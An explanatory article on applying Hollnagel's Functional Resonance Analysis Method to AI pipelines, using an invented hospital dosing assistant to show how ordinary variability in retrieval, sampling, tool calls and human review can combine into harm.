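# Functional Resonance Analysis of AI Pipelines: How Ordinary Variability Combines into Harm

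## What functional resonance analysis is

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way of studying how work gets done in systems that combine people, organisations and machines. Erik Hollnagel, then professor of human-machine interaction at Linköping University, first described it in 2004. The analyst describes a system as a set of activities that depend on one another, asks how much each varies on an ordinary day, and looks for ways these variations could combine to cause harm even when no part of the system has broken.

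In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI assistant to answer staff questions about drugs, and a pharmacist approves each answer before it goes to the ward. One evening a nurse asks for the dose of an antibiotic for a patient with "reduced kidney function" without saying how far it is reduced. The assistant finds the right guideline, assumes "reduced" means mildly reduced, as it usually does on that ward, and requests a dose from the hospital's calculator. The calculator is slow at that hour, so the answer reaches the pharmacist after four minutes instead of one. The drug round is about to start, so she spends twenty seconds on the answer, sees that the dose matches the guideline passage beside it, and approves it. But the patient's kidneys are severely impaired, and the dose harms him. Vague questions, late answers and hurried checks each occur every week in this hospital and almost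 never cause harm.

The assistant is an example of an AI pipeline, a chain of steps that together produce a result. Models do some of the steps, and other software and people do the rest. A retrieval step finds documents for the model to use, and a language model writes the answer. When the answer requires a calculation, the model sends a request, known as a tool call, to other software. Then a person reviews the answer.

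### From an accident model to a method

Hollnagel was working on accidents when he began developing functional resonance analysis. In *Framing the FRAM*, a review Hollnagel co-wrote, Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues (2020) trace the idea behind it to his 1983 remark that a theory of human action has to explain correct performance and error by the same mechanisms. Deliberate work on a method started around 2000, and Hollnagel published it in *Barriers and Accident Prevention* (2004) as the Functional Resonance Accident Model.

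An accident model is a general account of how accidents happen, and it largely determines what an investigator looks for. In H. W. Heinrich's domino model, published around 1930, each event triggers the next in a fixed order, so the investigator looks for a cause to remove. James Reason's Swiss cheese model of 1990 attributes accidents to unsafe acts combined with hidden weaknesses in the defences, so the remedy is to strengthen the defences. *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)* (Hollnagel, 2008) presents a third model alongside these two, in which accidents come from unexpected combinations of normal variation and prevention means monitoring and damping that variation. Rogier Woltjer prepared an early worked example, on the tail stabiliser of an MD-83 airliner, for *Capturing an Uncertain Future* (Hollnagel, 2006). The example linked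 the movement of the stabiliser's screw to the greasing of that screw, the checks for wear, the approval of maintenance intervals and the mechanics' workload.

The change of name resulted from annual meetings of the method's users, who call themselves the FRAMily and first met in 2007. According to Patriarca and colleagues, discussions at these meetings persuaded participants that the method was a procedure for describing any kind of work, whether or not an accident had happened. "Accident model" became "analysis method", which kept the initials, and Hollnagel's 2012 book presented the method under the new name.

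Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, argues that analysts using other methods impose a ready-made model of causes on whatever they study, while FRAM starts with no assumption about how a system is organised and yields a model only at the end. This is true of the layout, since a FRAM model has no fixed hierarchy or sequence, but less true of the explanation, because an analyst who looks for combinations of normal variation has already decided what kind of explanation to find.

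Patriarca and colleagues counted 193 documents on functional resonance analysis, and far more of them dealt with aviation than with any other field. The documents had 355 authors, 13 of whom wrote or co-wrote more than 40 per cent of them.

### What resonance means here

In mechanics, an object that can swing has a natural frequency, and small pushes at that frequency add up to a large swing. Hollnagel's 2008 slides give the London Millennium Bridge as an example. The bridge opened on 10 June 2000 and swayed severely as people walked across it, although no single walker could have moved it. It closed two days later and reopened in 2002 after engineers modified it.

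The direct inspiration, however, was stochastic resonance, in which random noise added to a signal too weak to detect can occasionally lift the two together above the detection threshold. In the 2006 slides, Hollnagel applied this idea to work. Each function, his word for an activity that produces a certain outcome, has a weak variation of its own, and the other functions form its environment. Their combined variation may push the total over the threshold, where people notice it as a near miss or harm to a patient. He later explained that he calls the effect functional rather than stochastic because people respond to their circumstances and to one another with some regularity, so the variation is not mere noise and an analyst can hope to understand it.

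The physical analogy is limited. A pharmacist's check has no natural frequency to calculate, as a bridge does, and no common unit measures both the vagueness of a question and the lateness of an answer. Functional resonance also doesn't need a long run of well-timed pushes, since one evening can be enough. The basic method is qualitative and has no formula for the size of an outcome, though some users want to change this. *From Mind Maps to Neurons*, a paper on the FRAM website, attaches measurable properties to the functions in an aircraft landing. It presents the result as a "pathway from metaphor to model" and describes its limits. For most purposes users still rely on the metaphor, which leads them to expect large effects when small variations coincide.

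### The four principles

Hollnagel rests the method on four principles. The examples that follow all belong to the invented hospital.

Under the principle of equivalence, success and failure have the same source. When a question is vague, for example, the assistant answers the likeliest reading. This habit gives dozens of nurses a useful answer at the first attempt, but one evening it produces the wrong dose. Making the assistant ask for clarification every time would prevent that failure but also remove much of its usefulness. Much safety work instead assumes that bad outcomes have their own causes, which an investigator can find and remove without affecting what goes well. Hollnagel calls this older outlook Safety-I and his own Safety-II. The contrast has helped practitioners rethink patient safety but remains contested, as acknowledged in *Resilience engineering concepts, Safety-II language,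 FRAM practice, and co-creating communities* (2026), Patient Safety Learning's summary of a paper by Mark Sujan and colleagues.

The principle of approximate adjustments explains why the source is the same. Nobody can specify work in every detail, so people adjust what they do to the time, tools and information they have. Because these are limited, the adjustments are approximate. The pharmacist spends longer on drugs she knows to be dangerous and less on routine ones, which is a sensible way to get through forty answers in an evening and usually works well enough.

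It is doubtful that a language model adjusts in this sense. In 2006 Hollnagel distinguished sharply between technical components, which like light bulbs perform uniformly until they fail, and people, whose normal performance varies. Language models fit neither category. They are machines, but the same question can produce different answers because the model picks each next piece of text from a probability distribution (a step called sampling), and an answer can be slightly off while everything works as designed. The method does not require a model to adjust to anything, but the model's output must vary without a breakdown. The 2018 guide already allows an "intelligent" assistant to carry out a function.

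The next principle is emergence. Hollnagel argues that the variation of one function is rarely large enough to cause an accident or even to count as a malfunction, but that several variations may combine into an outcome out of proportion to each. A test team at the hospital could examine the search, the model, the calculator and the pharmacist one at a time, find each within its target, and have no warning of the overdose. Hollnagel also calls such outcomes "non-causal", which seems too strong, because after the event anyone can follow the steps from the vague question to the wrong dose, and each step is an ordinary cause. The defensible claim, and all the method needs, is that studying the parts separately would not have revealed the outcome beforehand.

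The last idea is functional resonance itself, in which variations that coincide can amplify or damp one another. In the earlier case they amplified one another, because the late answer cut into the time for the check and so let the model's guess through. On a quiet evening, the same pharmacist, faced with the same vague question, rings the ward for the latest kidney result, and the guess does no damage. Resonance can also be beneficial. In *Using FRAM beyond safety*, Furniss used the method to examine positive as well as negative resonance, and so how a system can flourish or stall.

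### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Because the method studies the adjustments, an analyst has to find out what people really do. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) uses work-as-imagined for people's assumptions, spoken or not, about how work should go, and work-as-done for how it goes in practice. He traces the distinction to French ergonomics and a 1955 book by Ombredane and Faverge. French researchers used the terms prescribed work and real work. Daniellou adds that the prescription is itself part of the real work, an idea they developed fully only much later. For example, a rule that a pharmacist must approve every answer shapes her evening even when she cannot give each answer the attention the rule was meant to ensure.

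Hollnagel gives two reasons why work never exactly matches the procedure written for it. First, whoever writes a procedure has to imagine the working conditions as well as the work, and the conditions change. Second, a person who plans her own day notices by noon that the plan is off and corrects it, but a person who plans the work of others, elsewhere and in advance, gets little feedback. The designers of an AI pipeline who write "a pharmacist checks the answer against its source" are planning the work of others in this way. Hollnagel advises treating the gap as information about what shapes the work, and using it to keep the variation within acceptable limits. He advises against forcing the work back to the procedure, and against rewriting the procedure to match the work, which will have changed again by then.

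*Where the rubber meets the road* (Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel, 2015) applied FRAM to draft guidelines for intensive care units in Denmark and Australia, both of which appeared well written. The Danish draft covered the transfer of patients to a medical ward. Staff from both departments spent an hour and a half building a model with nine functions, and saw that much of the plan depended on a doctor and a nurse from each department meeting at short notice. They judged this unrealistic and looked for an alternative. They also found that no activity in the guideline supported its main purpose, which was to make patients and relatives feel secure.

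The Australian draft set out green, amber and red states for managing beds, in 22 functions. Many of these produced outputs that no other function used, and the step for releasing spare beds to surgery in the green state was missing. None of this had been evident from the text. The two cases show what these gaps look like and that clinicians new to FRAM could follow the model. They cannot establish how often FRAM finds gaps like these, or whether a careful reader would have found them without it, because there were only two cases and some of the paper's authors led the modelling in both.

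### The four steps and the question behind them

The analysis runs in four steps, which the 2018 guide sets out as follows.

1. The analysts identify the functions and describe each by as many as they need of six aspects: input, output, precondition, resource, time and control.
2. They characterise how far each function's output could vary in general, and how far it does vary in a particular situation.
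3. They follow the couplings, the links through which the output of one function feeds another, to find where variations could combine.
4. They recommend ways to monitor and manage the variation, damping it where it leads to harm and strengthening it where it leads to good results.

The introduction on the FRAM website adds a check of the model's completeness and consistency after the first step. In the 2006 version, the last step covered only barriers against variation and performance monitoring.

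Asking "which part failed?" gives an investigator a useful answer only if some part did fail. In the invented case, the investigator would settle on the pharmacist, because she was the last to see the dose, and would probably recommend reminding her to take more care. A FRAM analyst would begin with the evenings when the assistant's answers are right, ask what the pharmacist does with a vague question when she has time, and then ask why she didn't have time in this case. Hollnagel's slides describe a real event of this kind, a near miss in which two aircraft came within 1.6 nautical miles and 400 feet of each other. The controllers had changed their plan around a handover, two control sectors had conflicting goals, and time was short. The analysts found no root cause, only working methods, developed over many years, that were inadequate for that one combination of circumstances. Asking which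 part failed would still have been useful if the dose calculator had miscalculated, because a technician could have found the fault in minutes by testing it, without modelling the whole pipeline.

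## Describing an AI pipeline as functions

The analysis starts with a list of functions. Analysts name each function with a verb phrase for what has to happen, such as "draft the answer", and name whatever passes between functions with a noun, such as "draft answer". A function's name doesn't specify who performs it, so "draft the answer" fits a junior pharmacist as well as a language model. Hollnagel advises starting with four to six main functions, in any order, and outlining the whole activity before describing any part closely, which he calls breadth before depth. In root cause analysis, by contrast, analysts examine items in detail one by one before asking how they relate.

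The worked example is the invented hospital with one change. Suppose its managers rebuilt the assistant after the overdose so that the tool call fetches the patient's latest kidney result from the laboratory's records instead of getting a dose from a calculator. The model then works out the dose from this result and the guideline. The pipeline now has six main functions. A nurse asks a dosing question, search software retrieves guideline passages, the tool call fetches the kidney result, the model drafts an answer, a pharmacist reviews it, and the nurse gives the dose.

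### The six aspects

Each function can connect to others in six ways, which Hollnagel calls aspects.

- The input starts the function, or is the material that the function turns into its output. The nurse's question is the input to the search.
- The output is the result, which may be a thing, a piece of information or a decision.
- A precondition has to hold before the function begins, but does not start it.
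- A resource is something that the function needs while it runs, such as staff, tools or data. Hollnagel separates resources that the work uses up from "execution conditions", which only have to be there. A review uses up a pharmacist's minutes but not her knowledge of drugs.
- Control is whatever supervises or regulates the function so that it gives the intended output. It may be a procedure, a schedule, a computer program or the expectations of colleagues.
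- Time covers deadlines, durations and the order in which functions have to happen.

Analysts describe only the aspects that matter, but every function they study closely needs at least an input and an output. Hollnagel warns that describing only those two produces an ordinary flowchart. For the hospital's assistant, the flowchart would show the question leading to the search, the model and then the pharmacist. It would leave out the instructions that shape the draft and the start of the drug round, which limits the time for the review.

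Beginners often confuse inputs with preconditions. Hollnagel's test is whether the item can start the function. In the rebuilt assistant, guideline passages will start the draft even without a kidney result, because the software waits at most ten seconds for the result before prompting the model anyway. A kidney result alone never starts the draft, so the passages are an input and the result is a precondition.

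Even published models blur the line between inputs and preconditions. A paper by Tomohiro Oda and colleagues in *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (Macedo and Pierce, 2022) models the review of computer code. It treats the code as the input and a request from the quality control team as a precondition, without which no review starts. By Hollnagel's test, the request looks more like an input, though he considers the choice of label uncritical as long as the item appears somewhere in the model. The choice doesn't affect whether a link exists, but the label also records what should happen when the item is late. A function should wait for a missing precondition, whereas it may start without a resource and run short later.

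Resources and controls are easier to tell apart in a hospital meeting than in a language model. In their Australian guideline, Clay-Williams and colleagues modelled a function called "plan actions for next day". Its resources were the people who had to attend, including the nurse unit manager and two consultants. Its controls included the order of priority among cases and the unit's capacity for unplanned admissions. The number of nurses available was a precondition. A language model receives both its working material and its instructions as text, often in the same prompt. The analyst can list the hospital's drafting instructions as control and the guideline passages as input, but a sentence inside a passage, such as "always quote the adult dose", may steer the draft as an instruction would. An analyst who expects this should list the passages under control as well.

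Time overlaps with the other aspects. Hollnagel concedes that a deadline could count as a resource or a precondition, but he treats time as a separate aspect because of its special status. Clay-Williams and colleagues count a goal of finishing within a set period as a control. They also list interview questions for identifying the aspects. For an output, the analyst asks who will use it and whether that person has agreed that it is what they need. Pipeline designers could ask a pharmacist whether a draft that comes with a single guideline passage is what they need.

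### Couplings and the function table

Couplings between functions follow from how the analysts describe each function, and are not drawn separately. Two functions are coupled when an output of one is listed, under the same name, as an input, precondition, resource, control or time of the other. Anything listed under those five aspects must be the output of some function, and every output of a function under study must be listed under one of them for another function.

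Following this rule adds functions to the model. Hollnagel's teaching example is a cup of instant noodles, which he first describes with six functions, including "wait for 2–3 minutes". The waiting time is listed under the time aspect, but none of the six functions produces it. He therefore adds the function "read the instructions", which most people would have taken for granted.

The table applies the rule to the invented hospital. The first six rows list the main functions, and the other six list functions that supply what the main functions need or receive what they produce.

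| Function (performed by) | Input | Precondition | Resource | Control | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the dosing question (nurse) | drug due; query to the ward | – | – | – | round time | dosing question |
| Retrieve guideline passages (search software) | dosing question | – | current guidelines | – | – | guideline passages |
| Fetch the kidney result (model and laboratory lookup) | dosing question | – | laboratory records | – | – | kidney result |
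| Draft the answer (language model) | dosing question; guideline passages | kidney result | model version | drafting instructions | waiting limit | draft answer |
| Review the answer (pharmacist) | draft answer | – | pharmacists on duty; guideline passages; kidney result | review rule | round time | approved answer; query to the ward |
| Give the dose (nurse) | approved answer | – | – | – | round time | dose given |
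| Schedule the drug round (ward manager) | – | – | – | – | – | drug due; round time |
| Maintain the documents (pharmacy department) | – | – | – | – | – | current guidelines |
| Keep the laboratory records (laboratory) | – | – | – | – | – | laboratory records |
| Supply the model version (vendor and hospital IT) | – | – | – | – | – | model version; drafting instructions; waiting limit |
| Set staffing and review rules (hospital management) | – | – | – | – | – | pharmacists on duty; review rule |
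| Monitor the patient (ward staff) | dose given | – | – | – | – | – |

Sixteen items link the twelve functions through 22 couplings, because some items go to more than one function. For example, the kidney result is a precondition for drafting and a resource for the pharmacist, who can open it beside the answer. Drafting and reviewing each receive six couplings, more than any other function. Hollnagel suggests looking first at functions with many couplings, since variation can reach them from several directions. Only a closer analysis shows whether it does.

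The first six functions are foreground functions, whose variation the analysts study because it may affect the outcome. The rest are background functions, which the analysts assume to be constant during the activity. Earlier methods for assessing human reliability listed conditions such as staffing as "performance shaping factors". According to the glossary on the FRAM website, a FRAM analyst instead represents them as background functions, so staffing is treated as something people do and could do differently.

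A constant background function may still be wrong. A review rule that has not changed since January counts as stable even if it was already bad then. Whether a function counts as constant also depends on the period under study. The model version will normally stay the same for the few minutes that a dosing question takes, but the vendor may replace it several times over a year. Analysts studying the whole year would have to move "supply the model version" to the foreground and describe what starts, limits and controls it.

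Some analysts choose foreground functions by topic rather than by variation. Bos, Roorda and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing structured follow-up of neonatal and paediatric patients*, studied long-term check-ups at an Amsterdam children's hospital. They found 18 functions in the programme's plan and put 8 in the foreground because these concerned data collection, staff roles or feedback. This suited their aim of comparing plans with practice, but in a search for hazards it could leave a highly variable function in the background because it falls outside the chosen topics.

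### A quiet run and a busy run

The table describes potential couplings, which are those that could occur. An instantiation describes the couplings that are active in one run under given conditions. Hollnagel treats these active couplings as fixed for as long as the conditions last. Two runs of the invented pipeline show the difference.

In the quiet run, a nurse asks at three in the afternoon about an antibiotic for a patient with "reduced kidney function". The search and the lookup finish within two seconds, and the model drafts a dose from the kidney result. The pharmacist has nothing else waiting. She opens the result, sees that it is two days old, and sends a query to the ward. The nurse rings the laboratory and asks again with that morning's value. The pharmacist approves the second answer long before the six o'clock round. All 22 couplings are active.

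In the busy run, the same question arrives at ten to six. The laboratory system takes fourteen seconds to return the kidney result, but the waiting limit is ten seconds, so the model drafts without it and takes "reduced" to mean mildly reduced. Nine other answers are waiting for the pharmacist. She compares the dose with the guideline passage, does not open the kidney result, and approves the answer. Only 19 couplings are active, because the kidney result affects neither the draft nor the review, and no query goes back to the ward.

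The order of the functions has also changed. In the quiet run, fetching the result comes before drafting and can affect it, so Hollnagel would call fetching an upstream function and drafting a downstream one. In the busy run, the result arrives too late to affect the draft. "Upstream" and "downstream" have a definite meaning only within an instantiation, because the model itself has no fixed sequence. An accident investigation usually needs one instantiation that covers the whole event. For a risk assessment, the FRAM glossary recommends a set of instantiations, each for a different moment or set of conditions.

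### When to split, when to stop and how to check

Hollnagel sets no single correct level of detail, and one model can include functions at different levels. He suggests breaking down a foreground function if its variation may be significant. "Fetch the kidney result" is a candidate because it covers two steps: the language model writes a request, and the laboratory software answers it. The model might name the wrong patient or send no request, while the software might be slow. The analysts could replace the function with "request the kidney result" and "return the kidney result", linked by the lookup request. They could leave "give the dose" whole if it varied little.

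Following the rule in the glossary, analysts keep adding functions until no unexplained variability remains, that is, until they reach background functions, which they can assume to be stable. Suppose the pharmacy replaces a guideline at noon but the search index updates only at midnight, so the search returns the old text for twelve hours. "Maintain the documents" then varies within the period under study and belongs in the foreground, and the analysts must add the functions that supply its inputs and controls.

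Most analysts build their models in the FRAM Model Visualiser, a free program that draws each function as a hexagon with one corner for each aspect. *Instructions for use of the FRAM Model Visualiser (FMV)* (Hollnagel and Hill, 2020) explains that the program draws a line wherever two functions share an item and puts a red ring around any item that appears only once. The program also treats functions with only outputs or only inputs as background functions and shades them grey.

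The check only compares names. If one analyst types "kidney result" and another types "renal result", the program marks both as loose ends. A trailing space in one name has the same effect. The program also counts two aspects left blank as a match, and the false coupling this produces is harder to notice.

The Visualiser also includes an interpreter, which works through the functions in cycles to determine which couplings become active under stated conditions, according to its page on the FRAM website. By default, a function becomes active only when all its inputs and other aspects are present. The hospital model would stall immediately under this setting because one input of "ask the dosing question" is the pharmacist's query, which cannot exist until a question has already gone through the pipeline. Hollnagel and Hill note that feedback loops commonly cause such stalls. The analyst can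 set the interpreter to accept any one input as enough, and to ignore the kidney result when modelling the busy run.

A model that passes these checks may still lack necessary functions. According to the model-building guide on the FRAM website, the rule about loose ends "ensures that all the necessary functions will be defined", but this claims too much. The rule exposes a missing function only if somebody has listed an item that the function would supply or receive. If the analysts had never thought of the pharmacist's query to the ward, the program would have found nothing wrong. Hollnagel also advises showing the model to people who know the work but did not help to build it, which is a better safeguard.

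### Rating timing and precision

In the method's second step, the analysts describe how much each function's output could vary. They rate outputs because variation that never appears in an output cannot affect anything else. If the assistant words the same correct dose in five ways, and the pharmacist understands each equally well, the differences in wording don't count as variation in the output.

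Hollnagel's simple scheme has two ratings, one of which is timing. An output can be rated "too early", "on time", "too late" or "not at all", and "not at all" includes an output that arrives too late to be useful. In the hospital example, the kidney result from two days ago is arguably too early, and the one that took fourteen seconds is too late.

In terms of precision, an output is precise, acceptable or imprecise, depending on what the receiving function needs. A precise output meets that need and may reduce variation downstream. An acceptable output is usable, but the receiver has to adjust. An imprecise output is incomplete, incorrect, ambiguous or misleading, so the receiver has to interpret it or check it against something else, which takes time from other work.

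One output can need two precision ratings because precision depends on how the output is used. "Reduced kidney function" is precise enough for the search to find the right guideline, but not for the draft, which requires a number. The Visualiser has only one timing setting and one precision setting per function, so the analysts have to note the difference in the free-text description.

The scheme also fits language models badly in one respect. Hollnagel expects an imprecise output to cause extra work, because nobody can use it as it stands. But a wrong dose in a clear and confident sentence is easy to use. The pharmacist in the busy run spent no extra time on the draft, because nothing in it looked unfinished. Analysts therefore need to record both how imprecise an output is and how easily the receiver would notice.

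The FRAM glossary offers ten dimensions for cases where two ratings are too coarse, and several of them suit software. An output may concern the wrong object, such as another patient's kidney result. It may have the wrong quantity, as when the search returns twenty passages instead of three, or it may arrive out of sequence.

Variation in an output can come from three sources. Internal variation comes from the function, such as a pharmacist's tiredness or a language model's sampling. External variation comes from the conditions of the work, such as thin staffing or an overloaded server. Hollnagel includes social pressure in this category, so a ward's impatience with slow answers would count as external to the pharmacist. Upstream variation comes through a coupling, as when the draft depends on a vague question or an outdated passage. Hollnagel considers upstream variation the main reason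 outputs vary, and it is the basis of functional resonance. The Visualiser has no separate field for internal or external causes, so the analysts also have to write them in the description.

A potential rating covers what might happen under various conditions, and an actual rating covers what analysts should expect in a particular instantiation. For instance, the pharmacist's review could be early, late or hasty, but in the quiet run it was on time and precise. Hollnagel recommends starting with the potential rating, so that one scenario does not narrow the team's thinking.

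### Why a language model breaks the default assumption

The method supplies default assumptions for functions that nobody has observed closely. It assumes that human functions vary often and by large amounts. Organisational functions, such as setting staffing rules, change slowly, but their results can differ greatly. Technological functions, which include most information technology, do not vary significantly. Hollnagel reasons that engineers design machines to be predictable and reliable, and that any potential variation in a machine stays unrealised while it operates under normal conditions.

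This rests on Hollnagel's older idea that machines, unlike people, work uniformly until they fail, which the glossary calls the bimodal principle. According to the entry, software blurs the distinction because large programs can freeze or drift, but each component is still bimodal and the system is merely too complicated to describe.

A language model that drafts dosing answers does not fit the default, because sampling can make its output vary even under normal operating conditions. The analyst's ratings apply to the outputs of functions, not to components. It may be true that every chip and line of code either works or does not, as the bimodal principle holds, but that does not help the analyst rate the draft.

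Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, met this problem when they modelled a coding agent inside an AI company. They had to override the default, and suggested extending the method to cover functions that are neither traditionally technological nor human. The argument for a new category is that each existing profile fits only partly. Like a person, a language model can give a different output from one minute to the next, but it does not get tired during a shift. Like an organisation, it can also change rarely but by a large amount, when the vendor replaces the version.

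Overriding the default requires no change to the method, however. Hollnagel treats the three categories as practical conveniences, and the default applies only "unless there is reason to believe otherwise". In the Visualiser, an analyst can label the drafting function technological and still rate its output as imprecise. The risk is that analysts will keep the default without thinking about it. If the hospital's analysts accepted it for every piece of software, they would treat the search, the lookup and the draft as stable, and the nurse and the pharmacist would be the only sources of variation among the six main functions.

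The default can also be right for only one of the two ratings. The laboratory lookup copies a number from a record, so the analysts might reasonably rate its precision as stable and its timing as variable. To rate the search and the draft, they would need to run the same questions repeatedly and compare the outputs.

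## How retrieval, model output and tool calls vary

In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran such repeated tests on all three machine steps of an AI pipeline. Their numbers come from other systems and documents, so the invented hospital's analysts could not copy them into their own model, but could use them to see what sort of variation to expect and where it arises.

### Retrieval

The search step takes a question and returns the passages that match it best. Software cuts every document into chunks in advance, often a paragraph or a page long, and converts each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and looks for the chunks with the closest embeddings. Some systems also run a keyword search.

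The way documents are cut into chunks affects what the search can find. Suppose the invented hospital's guideline has a dosing table in one chunk and, in the next, the sentence that restricts the table to patients with healthy kidneys. The search may return the table alone. *Adaptive Chunking* (2026) compared three ways of cutting documents on 99 questions, with the same search settings and the same answering model. The one that chose a cutting method to suit the documents scored 67.68 per cent for retrieval completeness, which measures whether the passages contain what the answer needs, against 58.08 per cent for a widely used default. An automated score of the answers' correctness rose from 70.11 to 78.01 per cent, and the system answered 65 of the 99 questions instead of 49. With incomplete passages, the model more often replied that it did not know.

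The paper calls this an amplification because the best cutting methods differed by only 0.4 to 2.4 points in chunk quality, while the gaps in retrieval and correctness were 5 to 10 points. That comparison is weak, since chunk quality and correctness are measured in different units. The experiment does show that a change in retrieval alone can alter the answers, although the paper was evaluating its own method on a small set of questions.

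The points where a document is cut into chunks stay the same from one run to the next, so they vary only between documents or when someone rebuilds the collection with new settings. Retrieving more text to be safe can make answers worse. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found that an answering model's quality fell once it received more than about 2,500 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of a word). Overlapping neighbouring chunks brought no measurable benefit.

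The search for the nearest chunks also introduces variation. Comparing a question with every chunk takes too long in a large collection, so most systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only some of the chunks. A common version, HNSW, links each chunk to some of its neighbours and searches by following the links. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) traces the variation in approximate search to random choices in building the links, random starting points in methods that group chunks into clusters, and arithmetic that parallel processors carry out in varying order.

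The order in which chunks enter the index also affects search accuracy. HNSW's theory assumes a random order, but hnswlib, the reference software, inserts chunks in the order it receives them. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) reports that shuffling one test collection before indexing it raised the accuracy of the top ten results by 1.98 points on average. The gain was 3.71 points at the fastest search setting and 0.83 at the most thorough.

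*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) reports a test closer to the hospital's case. Suzuki works for a company that sells a pipeline designed to give identical outputs every time, which is a reason for some caution about his comparisons. He built indexes from 4,977 chunks of public documents on blood glucose meters and recorded the top six passages for each of 33 questions. When he rebuilt the hnswlib index in the same order on a single processor thread, all 33 lists stayed the same, but when he inserted the chunks in reverse order, only 5 did. Rebuilding an index in Elasticsearch, a search engine, with nothing altered changed 3 of the 33 lists. A list counted as changed even if two passages had only swapped places, so these figures don't measure how often a needed passage dropped out. With a more thorough search setting, every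 hnswlib rebuild gave the same lists, so much of this variation comes from default settings that favor speed.

Changed wording affects the step through its input. Two nurses may ask for the same dose in different words, and the search compares their words rather than what they meant. *Out of Style* (2025) tested retrieval-based answers on original and rewritten questions. In one set of results, scores for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models fell by roughly 15 to 40 per cent of their original value. These were mostly small models that have since been replaced, but newer systems react to wording too. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026), which covers a platform that searches geographical data, reports that paraphrasing the questions changed which system came first. On the paraphrases, GPT-5.5 scored 77 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 74, ahead of the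 platform's own search at 66. Opus had written the paraphrases, which may have helped it.

The collection also changes. If the invented hospital keeps last year's guideline beside this year's, and the two differ in a single dose, their embeddings will be almost identical. The question gives little basis for ranking the current version higher, so a slight difference in wording or arithmetic can put the old one first. The old version may still affect rankings for a while after it is deleted. When Suzuki added a document to Elasticsearch and then deleted it, the keyword scores changed for all 33 questions and the top six results changed for one, because the engine keeps deleted documents in its statistics until it clears them out.

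Small disturbances in retrieval do not always reach the answer. When Suzuki ran his company's pipeline on a different model of graphics processor, the retrieved text changed for 126 of 776 assessments. The final verdict changed for 4 of those 126 (3%) and for 30 of the 650 whose retrieved text was identical (5%), so the altered passages had no visible effect beyond the changes the new processor caused in the answering model. Many of the alterations may have been trivial, such as a misread character on a scanned page. Together with the chunking experiment, this suggests that retrieval disturbs an answer mainly when the one passage that matters is missing or replaced by an outdated one.

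A missing passage affects both the input to the draft and a resource for the review, so the pharmacist lacks the evidence that could have exposed the gap. Analysts would rate the retrieval output imprecise, even when it arrives on time.

### Sampling and temperature

In the invented hospital, the language model's prompt contains the question, the passages, the drafting instructions and, if it arrived in time, the kidney result. The model computes a score for every token that could come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them and adds it to the text. The process then repeats for the next token.

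Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, but probabilities must be positive and add up to one. The standard conversion, called softmax, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by their total. Temperature, written T, is a setting that divides every score before this conversion:

p₁ = e^(s₁/T) ÷ [e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + e^(s₃/T) + …]

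Here s₁ and s₂ are the scores of two tokens, and p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities. Dividing p₁ by p₂ cancels the totals and leaves the odds between the two tokens, e^((s₁ − s₂)/T). The odds at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T, so halving the temperature squares the odds and doubling it takes their square root.

Suppose the invented assistant is choosing a word to describe how much the patient's kidney function is reduced, and its three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0.

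| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mildly | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| moderately | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| severely | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At temperature 1, the odds of "mildly" over "severely" are e², or about 7.4 to 1. They rise to about 55 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and fall to about 2.7 to 1 at temperature 2. The same question would produce "severely" in about one draft in 11 at temperature 1 and one in 63 at 0.5. The rest of the answer, including the dose, builds on whichever word the model produces.

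Temperature never changes how the model ranks candidate words. If a patient's kidneys are severely impaired but the model gives the highest score to a different description, lowering the temperature makes that wrong description more frequent. A low setting makes drafts more alike, but it makes them better only if the right word has the highest score.

The small chance of drawing a less likely token also adds up over a long answer. If each of 200 tokens had a 99.9 per cent chance of being the most likely one, and the draws were independent, about 82 per cent of answers would use the most likely token at every step. The other 18 per cent would differ somewhere, usually in a harmless choice of words.

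### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one. The formula divides by the temperature, so at exactly zero the software takes the top token instead. The output should then be the same every time, "at least theoretically" (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025).

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He, explains why model output varies in practice. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The order of the additions determines which digits are lost. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. He took eight numbers that should add up to zero, summed them in 10,000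 random orders and got 102 different totals.

The same prompt can produce different output mainly because servers process requests from several users together, in a batch. The software divides up the sums differently for a batch of two than for a batch of two hundred, which changes the order of addition. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, which a user who sends the same prompt twice cannot see. Engineers often blame parallel processors, which may finish their share of a sum in a different order each time. Horace He argues that this is not the main cause, after repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and getting results that agreed to the last digit.

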